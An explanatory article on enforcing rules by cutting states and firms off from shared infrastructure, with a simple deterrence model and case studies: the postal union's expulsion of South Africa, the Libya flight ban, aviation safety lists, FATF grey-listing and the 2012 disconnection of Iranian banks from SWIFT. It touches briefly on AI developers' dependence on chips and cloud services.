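# Cutting states and firms off from shared infrastructure as a way to enforce rules, and its use against AI developers

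## What it means to cut a state or firm off from shared infrastructure

States and companies rely on systems that they share with others and mostly do not own, such as payment networks, the international post, airspace, cloud computing services and the supply of advanced chips. A cut-off is the withdrawal of a state's or firm's access to such infrastructure in order to punish that state or firm or change its conduct. Governments have cut off other governments, international organisations have cut off their own members, and companies have cut off customers, either on a government's orders or on their own initiative. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are possible targets because they train and run their systems on specialised chips that they buy from a few suppliers or rent in other companies' data centres.

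A cut-off harms its target by limiting what it can do and may take no money from it, whereas a fine takes money but leaves the violator connected. It also differs from force, which seizes or destroys the target's property, because the provider only stops providing a service. A cut-off is harder to distinguish from a trade embargo. In an embargo, a country stops its own trade with the target, which can look for other partners, perhaps at a worse price. A cut-off can also disrupt dealings with those other partners, because they use the same network. For example, a bank without access to the common messaging system has trouble paying even banks in countries that have no quarrel with it. Governments often impose cut-offs and embargoes together, along with asset freezes and arms bans, which makes it hard to tell which measure was responsible for the effect.

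Cutoffs can also differ in purpose. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, a much-cited critique, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) reserves the term "economic sanctions" for pressure that aims to change a government's political behaviour. He treats a "strategic embargo" separately, as withholding particular critical goods to prevent or delay an adversary's military improvements. The distinction matters for judging results, because a strategic embargo that causes a real delay may have achieved its purpose even if the target refuses every demand. Export controls on AI chips have elements of both.

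### Outcasting and its five design choices

Critics of international law have long argued that it cannot be real law because it has no police. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) replied that enforcement does not have to mean force. A legal system can also deny the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership, which the paper calls outcasting. In medieval Iceland, the general assembly, the Allthing, could outlaw a man, but other Icelanders carried out the sentence, mainly by refusing him the ordinary benefits of living among them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) works in a similar way. Its dispute body can rule that a member has broken the trade rules, and the member that complained then withdraws trade concessions from the offender.

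Hathaway and Shapiro sort such arrangements by five choices in their design, and they argue that each choice answers a practical difficulty.

An arrangement can permit other members to exclude a violator, or it can require them to. Members that exclude a violator lose a trading partner, so they may well not take part unless they are required to. In 1992, after the bombings of Pan Am Flight 103 and UTA Flight 772, the UN Security Council ordered all states to apply aviation, diplomatic and arms sanctions to Libya. Hathaway and Shapiro attribute Libya's eventual surrender of the suspects to the breadth of participation. They contrast this with the UN arms embargo on South Africa, which was voluntary from 1963 and became mandatory only in 1977.

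Adjudication means that a body with authority over the parties must find a violation before anyone may exclude the violator. This is useful where parties would otherwise be too tempted to exclude others. Domestic producers, for example, usually welcome a reason to keep out foreign goods, and requiring a ruling first makes it harder to use a supposed violation as a pretext. The requirement also delays exclusion, which gives the offender time to correct the violation and makes a cycle of retaliation less likely.

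A response in kind withholds the same sort of benefit that the violator withheld, as when postal services stop handling the mail of a country that obstructs theirs. Many rules can't be enforced this way. A state can't answer torture abroad by torturing its own citizens, for example. It can instead withhold some other benefit, and where none exists, treaty drafters can create one. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its parties trade some of those chemicals with one another but not with outsiders. This gives countries a reason to join, and a party that breaks the limits can lose the right to trade.

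Proportionality requires the harm to the violator to match the harm the violator did. This is easiest to judge when the response is in kind. UN economic sanctions have no such requirement.

Finally, an arrangement can let only the injured party exclude the violator, or let others join in. Injured parties are often too weak to enforce rules alone. The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against the United States over online gambling and received permission to suspend intellectual-property obligations worth up to $21 million a year. The country, which got 58.2 percent of its imports from the United States in 2007, had not used that permission by 2011. Bringing in third parties increases the pressure but also the risk that cooperation will break down, so treaties that allow it nearly always require adjudication.

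Four arrangements, as Hathaway and Shapiro classify them, show the range:

| Arrangement | Must others exclude? | Prior ruling? | In kind? | Proportional? | Who may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures under general international law | No | No | Yes | Yes | Injured state |
| WTO retaliation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Injured state |
| UN arms embargo on South Africa, 1963–77 | No | Yes | No | No | All members |
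| UN sanctions on Libya, 1992–2003 | Yes | Yes | No | No | All members |

The two authors acknowledge three limits to outcasting. It requires existing cooperation to withdraw, and Burma under military rule had so little left that further exclusion could hardly affect it. It also favours states that contribute a lot, because other states lose the most by excluding them. And it works without force only where the benefit depends on what the excluders do. A port can forbid a substandard oil tanker to sail, but if the crew sails anyway, someone has to stop the ship. By contrast, a state can break off diplomatic relations, and a cloud company can close an account, without the target's compliance.

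Some readers find the theory less new and less attractive than Hathaway and Shapiro do. *The role of outcasting in the world order* (2018), a response to their later book, describes outcasting as the old practice of reprisals and self-help, now known as countermeasures, and argues that it must be under international control. A reader of *Outcasting*, their summary for the international-law blog Opinio Juris, asked whether the postal union should have expelled the United States for invading Iraq, or whether only countries like Kenya need to worry. The objection is hard to answer, and Hathaway and Shapiro concede the inequality but reply that outcasting did not create it.

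### Why networks grow hubs

Most of the arrangements this theory describes are treaties with many members, and the theory does not explain how one country can sometimes shut another out almost alone. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, attributes this ability to the shape of networks.

A network consists of nodes (banks, say, or computers that route data) and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman argue that as economic networks grow, ties concentrate on a few nodes. Newcomers tend to connect where many others already have. A messaging service or a marketplace becomes more useful to each user as more users join. Running traffic through a central point is also cheaper than linking every pair separately, and the operators of well-connected nodes learn more, which makes those nodes worth connecting to. The result is a hub, through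 which so much traffic or supply passes that whoever controls it can exclude others. Physical networks are concentrated too. About 300 cables carry 97 percent of internet traffic between continents, and in 2008 a ship's anchor severed two of them off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

Hubs are hard to replace. A rival has to offer a better service and persuade many users to switch at the same time, since nobody gains by switching alone. Businesses built hubs for efficiency and profit, but this also gave the governments with authority over them a way to apply pressure. A hub state is a state with legal authority over the companies that run a hub.

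A hub state can use its position to watch others, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone. It can also exclude others from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, a government needs legal power over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that power, and it may have one without the other. The United States had jurisdiction over the largest internet companies and collected enormous amounts of data from them, under programmes such as PRISM. But when Farrell and Newman wrote, it had no comparable institutions for making those companies cut other states off, and several administrations had also believed that an open internet served American interests. The European Union had jurisdiction over SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send each other payment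 messages, but its financial regulation was fragmented and it had no counterpart to the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could act only when its member governments agreed unanimously.

Some markets have no hub that controls trade. Oil, for example, comes from many sellers. Where hubs lie in several jurisdictions, their governments have to act together. The theory also implies that a hub state loses some of its power by using it, because targets and onlookers start building alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain held a near monopoly over the communications that served international trade and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman think defection by American allies would do more damage than defection by adversaries, because the allies control important nodes themselves or could plausibly build replacements.

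### A simplified model of the threat

How heavily a threatened cut-off weighs with its target depends on the size of the damage and on how long it lasts. The following model is a simplification, but it brings out the part that time plays. Let *p* be the chance that a violation leads to a cut-off, *L* the loss for each month without access, *T* the substitution time (the number of months that the target needs to replace what it has lost) and *B* the gain from the violation. The threat deters when

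*p* × *L* × *T* > *B*.

Suppose a company would gain $90 million by breaking a rule. Losing a service it depends on would cost it $20 million a month, and finding a replacement would take ten months. If the company puts the chance of a cut-off at 50 percent, its expected loss is 0.5 × 20 × 10, or $100 million, so it obeys. If it first prepares a partial substitute that shortens the replacement time to eight months, the expected loss falls to $80 million and breaking the rule becomes profitable. To deter the company again, whoever is making the threat would have to raise the chance of a cut-off above about 56 percent.

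After a cut-off has begun, the arithmetic changes. The months already lost are gone whatever the target does, and all that the other side can offer is relief from the months that remain. If *t* months have passed, that relief is worth *L* × (*T* − *t*). The target also has to believe that it will get it. Call *q* the chance, in the target's eyes, that compliance really brings access back. It gives in when

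*q* × *L* × (*T* − *t*) > *B*,

assuming that compliance still means giving up the whole gain. With the original ten-month substitution time, the offer on the first day is worth $200 million, and the company will accept it if it sees at least a 45 percent chance that the other side keeps its word. After five months the offer is worth $100 million and the company has to be more than 90 percent sure. After six months the remaining loss is $80 million, less than the gain, and even a perfectly believable promise comes too late. Leverage is therefore greatest at the start and runs out before the substitute is finished.

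Trust also matters before a cut-off, because a company has less reason to obey if it thinks it may lose access anyway. If the company in the example expects a 30 percent chance of losing access even when it obeys, obeying lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points. Obeying then reduces its expected loss by $40 million instead of $100 million. If a government is as likely to cut off those who comply as those who don't, the threat gives no one a reason to comply.

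Clear conditions for restoring access help. Under the 1992 resolution on Libya, sanctions would end when the Security Council decided that Libya had complied, and the Council lifted them in 2003, more than eleven years later. The economists Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues had long urged governments to plan how they would unwind sanctions and restore normal commerce. According to the preface of their book *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), governments neglected that advice in Haiti, Panama and Iraq.

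The model leaves out a good deal. Monthly losses usually shrink as partial substitutes arrive, though some substitutes never become as good as the original. The party imposing the cut-off also suffers losses, which affect how long it will persist. Most importantly, *L* is supposed to be the loss to whoever decides, and in a state that is often a small group. Pape observes that unpopular rulers can shift the burden onto their opponents, and that nationalism makes whole societies willing to bear considerable hardship before yielding to foreigners. The model probably fits a company answerable to its shareholders better than it fits a government.

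### Legal bases

The UN Security Council has the broadest legal authority to order a cut-off. Once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may call for measures short of armed force under Article 41 of the UN Charter. The article's examples, which mostly involve shared infrastructure, include interrupting economic relations, rail, sea and air links, and "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". If the Council decides on such measures, member states must take part, and under Article 103 this duty overrides their trade agreements. Such a decision is hard to get because any of the five permanent members can veto it. By Pape's count, the Council imposed mandatory sanctions only twice in the UN's first four decades, on Rhodesia and South Africa, and then eight times in the early 1990s.

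A state acting without the Council may be able to take countermeasures under the law of state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001. A countermeasure would ordinarily break an international obligation, but the law excuses it because another state broke an obligation first. It must aim to make the offender stop and repair the harm, be commensurate with the injury, and end when the offender complies.

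The standard example is a 1978 dispute between France and the United States. An American airline flew passengers to London and moved them to a smaller aircraft for Paris. France held that the change of planes violated their air services agreement, and French authorities sent an American plane back to London without letting it unload. The US Civil Aeronautics Board then ordered French airlines to file all their schedules for flights to and from the United States, but withdrew the order when both governments agreed to arbitration. The tribunal accepted that countermeasures must have some degree of equivalence with the alleged breach. Hathaway and Shapiro use their own classification, in which countermeasures are in kind and open only to the injured state, though they do report reluctance in the Commission to let uninjured states join in. A state that never promised a service can withdraw it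 without having to justify this as a countermeasure, and lawyers call such a withdrawal retorsion.

Hub states can also act through national law. A government designates, or formally lists, a person, firm or body and restricts dealings with it. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control maintains such lists, and the Commerce Department keeps the Entity List of parties to which suppliers may not send controlled items without a licence. Under secondary sanctions, a government also threatens to penalise third parties that keep dealing with the target. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, even those with no presence in the United States.

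Designation backed by secondary sanctions combines two of the five design choices in an unusual way, because it draws in third parties without an international body first ruling on the case. Hathaway and Shapiro found a working example in international law for only one of the eight possible designs with that pairing. Treaty makers seem to avoid it because it invites retaliation and can cause cooperation to break down. A hub state that acts alone runs the same risk.

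The last basis is the contract between provider and customer. Cloud and software companies commonly reserve the right to suspend an account if the customer breaches the terms of service or the law forbids them to serve that customer. This can be the fastest route, since the provider can act on its own reading of the contract and leave the customer to challenge the decision afterwards.

### How often sanctions succeed

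No general success rate exists for cut-offs, and the available figures cover economic sanctions of all kinds, many of which involved no hub. The best-known count comes from Hufbauer and colleagues, who began collecting cases in 1982. Their 1990 edition covered 115 episodes since 1914 and classed 40 as successes, a little over a third. The 2007 edition, which covered 174 episodes up to 2000, did not change that conclusion.

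Pape reexamined the 40 successes and accepted five, about 4 percent of the 115 cases. In 18 of the others, he argued, direct or indirect force had decided the outcome. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concessions demanded of it. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were indeterminate. The two counts differ partly because Hufbauer and colleagues looked for cases in which sanctions contributed to a good outcome, while Pape asked what sanctions achieve by themselves. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, contested his recount, and the argument continued in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape's test is severe, since it gives sanctions no credit where force was also at work, but it is the right test for anyone who proposes to rely on a cut-off alone.

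A newer collection, the Global Sanctions Database, covers sanctions since 1950. The New York Times (2022) reported that the United States was responsible for 42 percent of its cases, the European Union for 12 percent and the United Nations for 7 percent. Yoto Yotov, an economist who works on the database, told the newspaper that sanctions are "economically very, very painful" but do not necessarily reach their ultimate goals. In recent estimates, sanctions again succeed about a third of the time on average. All such figures depend on how researchers treat threats, because a government that gives in before a sanction takes effect may never be counted.

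## Mail, air travel and banking: exclusion by international bodies

International bodies exclude states in two ways. Members sometimes vote to punish a government for its conduct, as when the Universal Postal Union expelled South Africa over apartheid and the UN Security Council banned flights to and from Libya. In other cases, inspectors check whether a country's regulators meet a published standard, and restrictions follow if they don't. Aviation safety ratings work this way, as do the lists of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Some proposals for an international AI agreement would copy the second method.

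### South Africa and the postal union

The Universal Postal Union dates from a treaty signed in Berne in 1874. Its *Constitution & General Regulations* lists the founding rules, under which members form a single postal territory for exchanging letters, guarantee freedom of transit across it, and standardise their charges, though less strictly now than at first. Someone in Kenya can therefore put Kenyan stamps on a letter to Norway. The Kenyan post keeps the postage, the countries in between pass the letter on, and the Norwegian post delivers it like domestic mail. Later revisions added payments between postal services to compensate for unequal traffic.

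The Union carries no mail itself. Each national post controls its own part of the network, so a country loses its mail only if other posts stop handling it. The 1947 postal convention allowed posts to do this in one situation, when a country obstructed transit, and required them to give notice by telegraph first, as Hathaway and Shapiro report. South Africa's opponents were objecting to apartheid and did not accuse it of obstructing mail.

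On 5 June 1964, the Universal Postal Union's congress in Vienna voted to expel South Africa by 58 votes to 30, with 26 abstentions. Several delegates called the resolution illegal because a country could be expelled only for violating the Union's own rules, according to *Universal Postal Union* (2009). South Africa evidently remained a member, since congresses took up the matter again in 1969 and 1974. The 1974 congress, in Lausanne, excluded the South African government from that congress and all other meetings. Its resolution, reprinted in the Union's *Compendium of Congress decisions* (1985), cites UN General Assembly resolutions against apartheid and a similar exclusion by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 1973. The resolution kept South Africa from taking part in the Union's decisions but did not affect its mail.

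The next congress, in Rio de Janeiro, voted on 18 September 1979 to expel South Africa altogether. The delegates did not instruct anyone to stop handling South African mail, and they set no procedure for readmission. Many governments refused to accept the decision. The United Nations Treaty Series (1981) reproduces their declarations under *Constitution de l'Union postale universelle*. The nine members of the European Economic Community objected that the Union's constitution contained no provision for expulsion, and said they still considered South Africa a member and would maintain relations with its postal service. The United States and Austria also promised to go on treating it as a member. Japan complained that a simple majority had settled such an important question, and Canada warned that it would have to review its relations, including financial commitments, with any organisation whose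 members insisted on breaking its constitution.

South Africa then rejoined the postal union through the ordinary admission procedure. According to *UPU Membership*, countries outside the UN need the approval of two-thirds of the union's members to join, but UN members, as South Africa still was, can accede without it. The Swiss government, which handled the paperwork, notified the other members of South Africa's accession with effect from 19 June 1981, 21 months after the vote in Rio.

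African governments tried to close this route by repeating the vote. In February 1982 the Organization of African Unity's *Resolution on the Expulsion of South Africa from the Universal Postal Union* (1982) urged them to campaign for the expulsion to be reaffirmed at every congress. The Hamburg congress voted for exclusion again on 22 June 1984, and the same dispute followed. In declarations digitised by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (2022), Ireland, France, Australia and the Netherlands called the decision legally ineffective. The United States repeated that it would still treat any country expelled in this way as a member. Austria objected that expulsion would deprive the whole population of postal service, and pointed out that the 1974 congress had asked postal administrations to keep exchanging mail as far as possible even in wartime.

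Mail probably continued, at least between South Africa and the Western countries that rejected the votes, since several of them had promised in writing to carry on as before. These promises come from opponents of the expulsion and include no figures on letters carried, so they don't show what happened elsewhere. Governments that supported the expulsion were free to refuse South African mail, and some may have done so. But South Africa had little need for a substitute network, because other large users of the existing one still handled its mail.

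South Africa was not formally readmitted to the postal union until apartheid ended. *Meeting of UPU Executive Council* records that the council put off the question until February 1994, and South Africa rejoined later that year. The ITU's governing council had already voted unanimously on 10 May, the day Nelson Mandela became president, to restore the country's right to take part in that organisation, according to the ITU's *South Africa to resume its full rights in the International Telecommunication Union* (1994). The postal votes deserve little credit for the end of apartheid. Internal resistance, an arms embargo, trade sanctions and the withdrawal of foreign lenders all put more pressure on the government than a disputed expulsion that left much of the country's mail moving.

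International organisations returned to exclusion as a punishment after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Outcasting the Aggressor* (Buscemi, 2022) lists 13 that restricted Russia's membership, participation or services between 24 February and 20 June of that year. Five of them had no specific provision for the measures they took. The European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations, for example, suspended Russia and Belarus with 34 members in favour, one abstaining and 11 absent. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea suspended Russia under a convention that mentions suspension only for members who fail to pay. Buscemi considers apartheid South Africa the nearest precedent. As in that case, a country that loses its seat in a coordinating body can still exchange letters and calls as long as foreign operators keep handling them.

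### The ban on flights to and from Libya

The Security Council, unlike the postal congress, could order every government to take part. In January 1992 it urged Libya to cooperate with investigations into the Pan Am and UTA bombings. Libya did not hand over the two men suspected of destroying the Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, and on 31 March the Council adopted Resolution 748. From 15 April, every state had to deny aircraft travelling to or from Libya permission to take off from, land in or fly over its territory, unless a UN committee had approved the flight on humanitarian grounds. States also had to stop supplying Libya with aircraft and parts, and servicing and insuring its planes.

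Each government controlled its own airports and airspace, so the ban could start about two weeks after the vote and needed no cooperation from Libya. Travellers could still take a slower route, flying to Tunisia or Malta and continuing by road or ferry. Resolution 883, adopted in November 1993, added a freeze on Libyan government funds abroad and a ban on some oil equipment. But Libya could still export oil, its main source of income, and use the proceeds of new sales.

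Libya held out for seven years, though it did not reject every form of trial. In 1994 Robert Black, a Scottish law professor, proposed that a court sitting in the Netherlands should try the two men under Scottish law, and their Libyan lawyer accepted. Britain and the United States insisted on a trial in Scotland or America. By 1998 other governments were losing patience with the sanctions. In June the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the flight ban in September unless Britain and the United States agreed to a neutral venue.

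In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to have the two Lockerbie suspects tried in the Netherlands before Scottish judges. In Resolution 1192, the UN Security Council promised to suspend its sanctions on Libya once the suspects arrived there, and threatened additional measures if they did not. Libya delivered the two men on 5 April 1999, and the sanctions were suspended the same day. The Council formally lifted them in September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to compensate the victims' families.

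Scholars dispute how much the flight ban contributed. Hathaway and Shapiro credit the participation of all UN members. The political scientist Ian Hurd argued in 2005 that Libya had persuaded many governments that the sanctions were unfair, and that Britain and the United States compromised because compliance was breaking down. The timing supports Hurd, because the 1998 offer was close to the plan that the suspects' lawyer had accepted four years earlier. Still, Libya would have had much less reason to surrender anyone if it had not wanted the sanctions to end. A clear promise of suspension also gave it more reason to expect relief than the original resolution's vaguer terms had.

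The flight ban's own share is even harder to estimate because Libya was also under the UN asset freeze and a separate American embargo dating from 1986, and oil prices collapsed in 1998. Hathaway and Shapiro note that Libya's economy grew 13 percent in 2003 and expanded rapidly in later years. Those figures don't show how much the ban had hurt the economy, since it had been suspended since 1999 and oil prices rose over the same period.

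### Aviation safety ratings and bans

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards that most countries have accepted. Each country's aviation authority is supposed to license pilots and inspect airlines according to these standards. ICAO audits the authorities, but it cannot close airports to airlines from a country that fails its audit. The United States and the European Union can close their own airports to those airlines.

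The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating foreign aviation authorities in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. An assessment often begins when an airline applies to fly to the United States. The FAA then sends a team to assess the airline's home authority rather than the airline. The team checks whether the country has adequate aviation law and regulations, enough qualified inspectors, proper procedures for licensing and surveillance, and a way of making airlines correct safety problems. The FAA discusses the findings with the authority before deciding. A country goes into Category 1 if its authority meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it does not.

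After a downgrade to Category 2, a country's airlines may continue their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but may not add new ones. American airlines may no longer sell seats on those foreign airlines' flights under American flight numbers. An airline that did not already fly to the United States can't start with its own aircraft and crews, though it can hire both from an airline in a Category 1 country. To regain Category 1, the country's aviation authority has to correct the deficiencies and pass another assessment.

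The European Union can ban an individual airline or every airline that a country licenses. It created its common list of banned airlines under a 2005 regulation, after a series of fatal crashes, and first published it in March 2006. The European Commission gathers evidence from sources including inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports, ICAO audits and accident reports. It considers whether an airline has serious safety deficiencies, whether the airline is able and willing to correct them, and whether its home authority is able and willing to supervise it. The airline can see the evidence and reply, and experts from the member states examine the case before the Commission decides. An airline on the main list may not fly to the EU, while one on a second list may fly only under conditions, such as using particular aircraft. To have a ban lifted, an airline or authority submits proof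 that it has improved. European officials may visit to check, and the member states' experts hear the case again.

After two serious accidents in Indonesia in early 2007, the FAA put the country in Category 2 in April, and the EU banned all of its airlines in July. Indonesia adopted a new aviation law in 2009 and strengthened its inspections. That July, the EU removed the national carrier, Garuda, and three other airlines from its list, and Garuda resumed flights to Amsterdam in 2010. The FAA restored Category 1 in August 2016. The EU cleared the last Indonesian airlines in June 2018, almost eleven years after the ban. During the ban, Indonesians could still fly to Europe with foreign airlines, so it hurt Indonesian carriers more than passengers.

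Indonesia's case shows that an excluded country can reform and return, but not that the ban made flying safer. Indonesia had its own reasons to act after the accidents, and aviation safety was improving in most of the world. Fatal crashes are also too rare in any one country to simply compare the years before and after a downgrade. In October 2018, four months after the EU lifted its last restrictions, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Investigators found serious faults in the aircraft's design as well as failures in maintenance and crew response. It would be misleading either to count that crash against Indonesia's regulators or to leave it out. A better study would compare many downgraded countries with similar ones that kept their rating, using incidents and inspection findings as well as crashes.

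### How the FATF lists countries

The Group of Seven (G7) governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It controls no shared infrastructure itself, so its influence depends on how governments and banks respond to its judgements. Teams of officials from other countries assess how well a country combats money laundering and the financing of terrorism. They rate its laws and institutions against 40 recommendations and its results against 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators find and prosecute launderers. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, a country could qualify for review if it received one of the two lowest ratings on at least 20 recommendations, or if its effectiveness was rated low or moderate on at least nine outcomes, including at least two rated low.

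A country that met one of these tests normally had a year to improve. If important weaknesses remained, the FATF's members could place it under "increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. The government then agrees to an action plan with deadlines and reports its progress. Once the FATF considers the plan substantially complete, assessors visit to check that the reforms are working and likely to last. The members then decide whether to remove the country from the list.

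The FATF asks its members to take a country's grey-listing into account when they assess risk, but not to apply stricter checks to every customer from that country. Some governments go further. The EU usually adds grey-listed non-member countries to its own list of high-risk jurisdictions, and banks in the EU must then examine transactions with them more closely. The black list covers countries with more serious deficiencies. The FATF calls for enhanced checks on these countries and, in the gravest cases, countermeasures such as limits on financial dealings. In October 2025 North Korea and Iran were subject to countermeasures, and Myanmar to enhanced checks. A blacklisted country also has to complete an action plan to get off the list.

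Throughout its dealings with the FATF, South Africa's government knew what it had to do, which it could hardly have learned from the postal union's resolutions. The FATF's evaluation, published in October 2021, found shortcomings on 20 of the 40 recommendations and no more than moderate effectiveness on any of the 11 outcomes. Parliament amended several laws in late 2022, but the FATF still put the country on the grey list in February 2023, with 22 actions to complete. Most concerned enforcement, including more investigations of serious money laundering and better information about who really owns companies. In June 2025 the FATF found that South Africa had substantially completed the plan. Assessors visited in July, and the country left the list in October, 32 months after joining it.

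The best-known estimate of the cost of grey-listing comes from a 2021 IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They studied 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose control variables, and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. They separately estimated reductions of 3.0 percent of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9 percent for portfolio investment and 3.6 percent for other flows, mostly loans and deposits.

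These are very large effects for a measure that requires no bank to stop lending. Some of the damage may have other causes, because a government whose institutions are weakening is more likely both to be listed and to lose investors. The method can adjust for such problems only where the data capture them. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined payment messages between banks in 2016 and found a smaller effect. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The two studies measured different things, so the smaller result doesn't refute the larger. Both suggest that banks and investors respond to listing, though probably not always as strongly as the IMF estimate implies.

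Governments also respond to being listed. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in 2019 that listed countries made the financing of terrorism a crime sooner than comparable countries that the FATF had not listed. But passing a law is easier than enforcing it, and the evidence that listing reduces money laundering is much weaker. Launderers hide their transactions, so researchers have no reliable count of the crime before and after a listing.

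### Complaints about unequal treatment and overcompliance

Critics object that both kinds of audit fall mainly on poorer countries. In October 2023, about half of the countries on the FATF's grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa. Most of the countries whose airlines the EU bans as a group are also African, and the African Airlines Association has complained that the list damages the reputation of safe carriers as well as unsafe ones. The Commission replies that it applies technical criteria to every country and that the EU helps authorities meet them. The FAA similarly points out that it applies ICAO standards, which the rated countries have accepted.

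Uneven results don't prove bias, since a poor country may have too few inspectors or financial investigators. But a list may not identify the largest risks, because far less money may be laundered through a small economy with weak laws than through a financial centre with better laws and much more business. The FATF accepted part of this criticism in October 2024, when it changed its rules for the new round of evaluations. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It will normally review the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and it gives those it reviews two years to improve instead of one. The FATF expected these changes to halve the number of countries with limited capacity on its list.

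Banks may also cut off more services than anyone has asked them to, which is called overcompliance. This can hurt people who had no part in the weaknesses an audit found. A large bank earns little from handling a small country's payments and risks a heavy fine if one of them turns out to be criminal, so it can be cheaper to close the accounts of that country's banks. The number of banks providing such cross-border services fell by about a fifth worldwide between 2011 and 2018. Grey-listing can't explain all of that decline, because unlisted countries were also affected and banks were cutting unprofitable business generally.

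The FATF says that its standards do not call for banks to cut off whole classes of customers, and that banks should judge risks case by case. It began studying the standards' unintended consequences in 2021, and in February 2025 it revised Recommendation 1 to emphasize proportionate checks and access to financial services more. But the FATF has no authority over individual banks, which answer to national regulators. A bank has little reason to keep a small, risky customer unless its regulator makes clear that honest mistakes will not bring a ruinous penalty.

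## Iran's banks and the SWIFT payment messaging network

Iranian banks have twice lost access to SWIFT, the main network for messages between banks. The European Union ordered the first disconnection in March 2012 as part of an international effort to limit Iran's nuclear programme. Iran agreed to limits in 2015, and most of the banks regained access the following year. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again in November 2018, under American pressure and against the EU's wishes, and no lasting agreement has followed. Several other sanctions hit Iran in the same months as the first disconnection, though advocates of financial cut-offs often cite it as their best example.

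### What SWIFT does

SWIFT carries payment instructions but does not hold or move money. Banks founded it in 1973 to improve on telex, and it now connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. About 2,400 of them own it, according to SWIFT, and elect its 25 directors. The central banks of the large Western economies and Japan oversee it, led by the National Bank of Belgium.

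SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law, so it has to obey EU regulations. It says that only governments may decide on sanctions and that it cannot choose which country's sanctions to follow. The United States has no comparable authority over a Belgian company, but it can put pressure on SWIFT in other ways because SWIFT has a data centre in Virginia, American banks are among its owners, and most of its directors come from banks that need to do business in dollars.

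Suppose an Iranian importer owes a German manufacturer €500,000 for machinery. The importer's bank in Tehran keeps a euro account at a correspondent bank in Frankfurt, which makes payments on its behalf. The Tehran bank takes rials from the importer's account and sends the Frankfurt bank a SWIFT message with the amount and the names and accounts of both parties. The Frankfurt bank checks the names against sanctions lists, takes €500,000 out of the Tehran bank's account and passes it to the manufacturer's bank through the euro area's settlement system, so the money never leaves Europe.

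After disconnection, the Tehran bank can't send that message. It could try telex or fax, since its euro account does not depend on SWIFT, but someone in Frankfurt would have to verify each instruction by hand. In 2012 the Frankfurt bank would have had to refuse anyway, because the EU had already frozen the assets of the banks it disconnected. The importer might instead give rials to an exchange house in Tehran, whose partner in Dubai controls a trading company with an ordinary bank account. The trading company pays the manufacturer, and its Dubai bank sends a normal SWIFT message that does not mention Iran. The machinery may still arrive, but the importer has had to pay and trust several middlemen.

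Within the EU, disconnection from SWIFT added little to the asset freeze. It mattered more for banks in countries such as India and Turkey, which the EU freeze did not bind. Any that kept handling transfers from Tehran now had to do so without the messaging system they used for nearly everything else.

### The disconnection of March 2012

From 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which can fuel power stations or bombs, and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran refused. The EU went further and froze the assets of many Iranian banks, but they could still use SWIFT. In early 2012 an American advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, campaigned for SWIFT to remove them. In February a US Senate committee approved a bill that would let the president penalise SWIFT and its directors if they kept serving the banks. Two weeks later SWIFT said it was ready to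 disconnect the banks once the EU had clarified the law.

On 15 March, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) added a single paragraph to the existing sanctions. It prohibited the supply of "specialised financial messaging services, which are used to exchange financial data" to the people and bodies whose assets the EU had frozen. SWIFT (2012) set the banks' disconnection for 16:00 GMT on Saturday 17 March. Its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". Regulation 267/2012 repeated the ban the following week, after the banks had been disconnected.

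Contemporary reports disagree about how many Iranian banks SWIFT cut off. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put the number at about 30, while the Financial Times, as quoted in The World's *SWIFT cuts ties with Iran over EU sanctions* (2012), put it at 40. The ban covered only Iranian banks that the EU had listed, so Mark Dubowitz of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, overstated its scope when he called Iran the first country "to be thrown out of SWIFT" in an FDD statement (2012).

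### What else hit Iran in 2012

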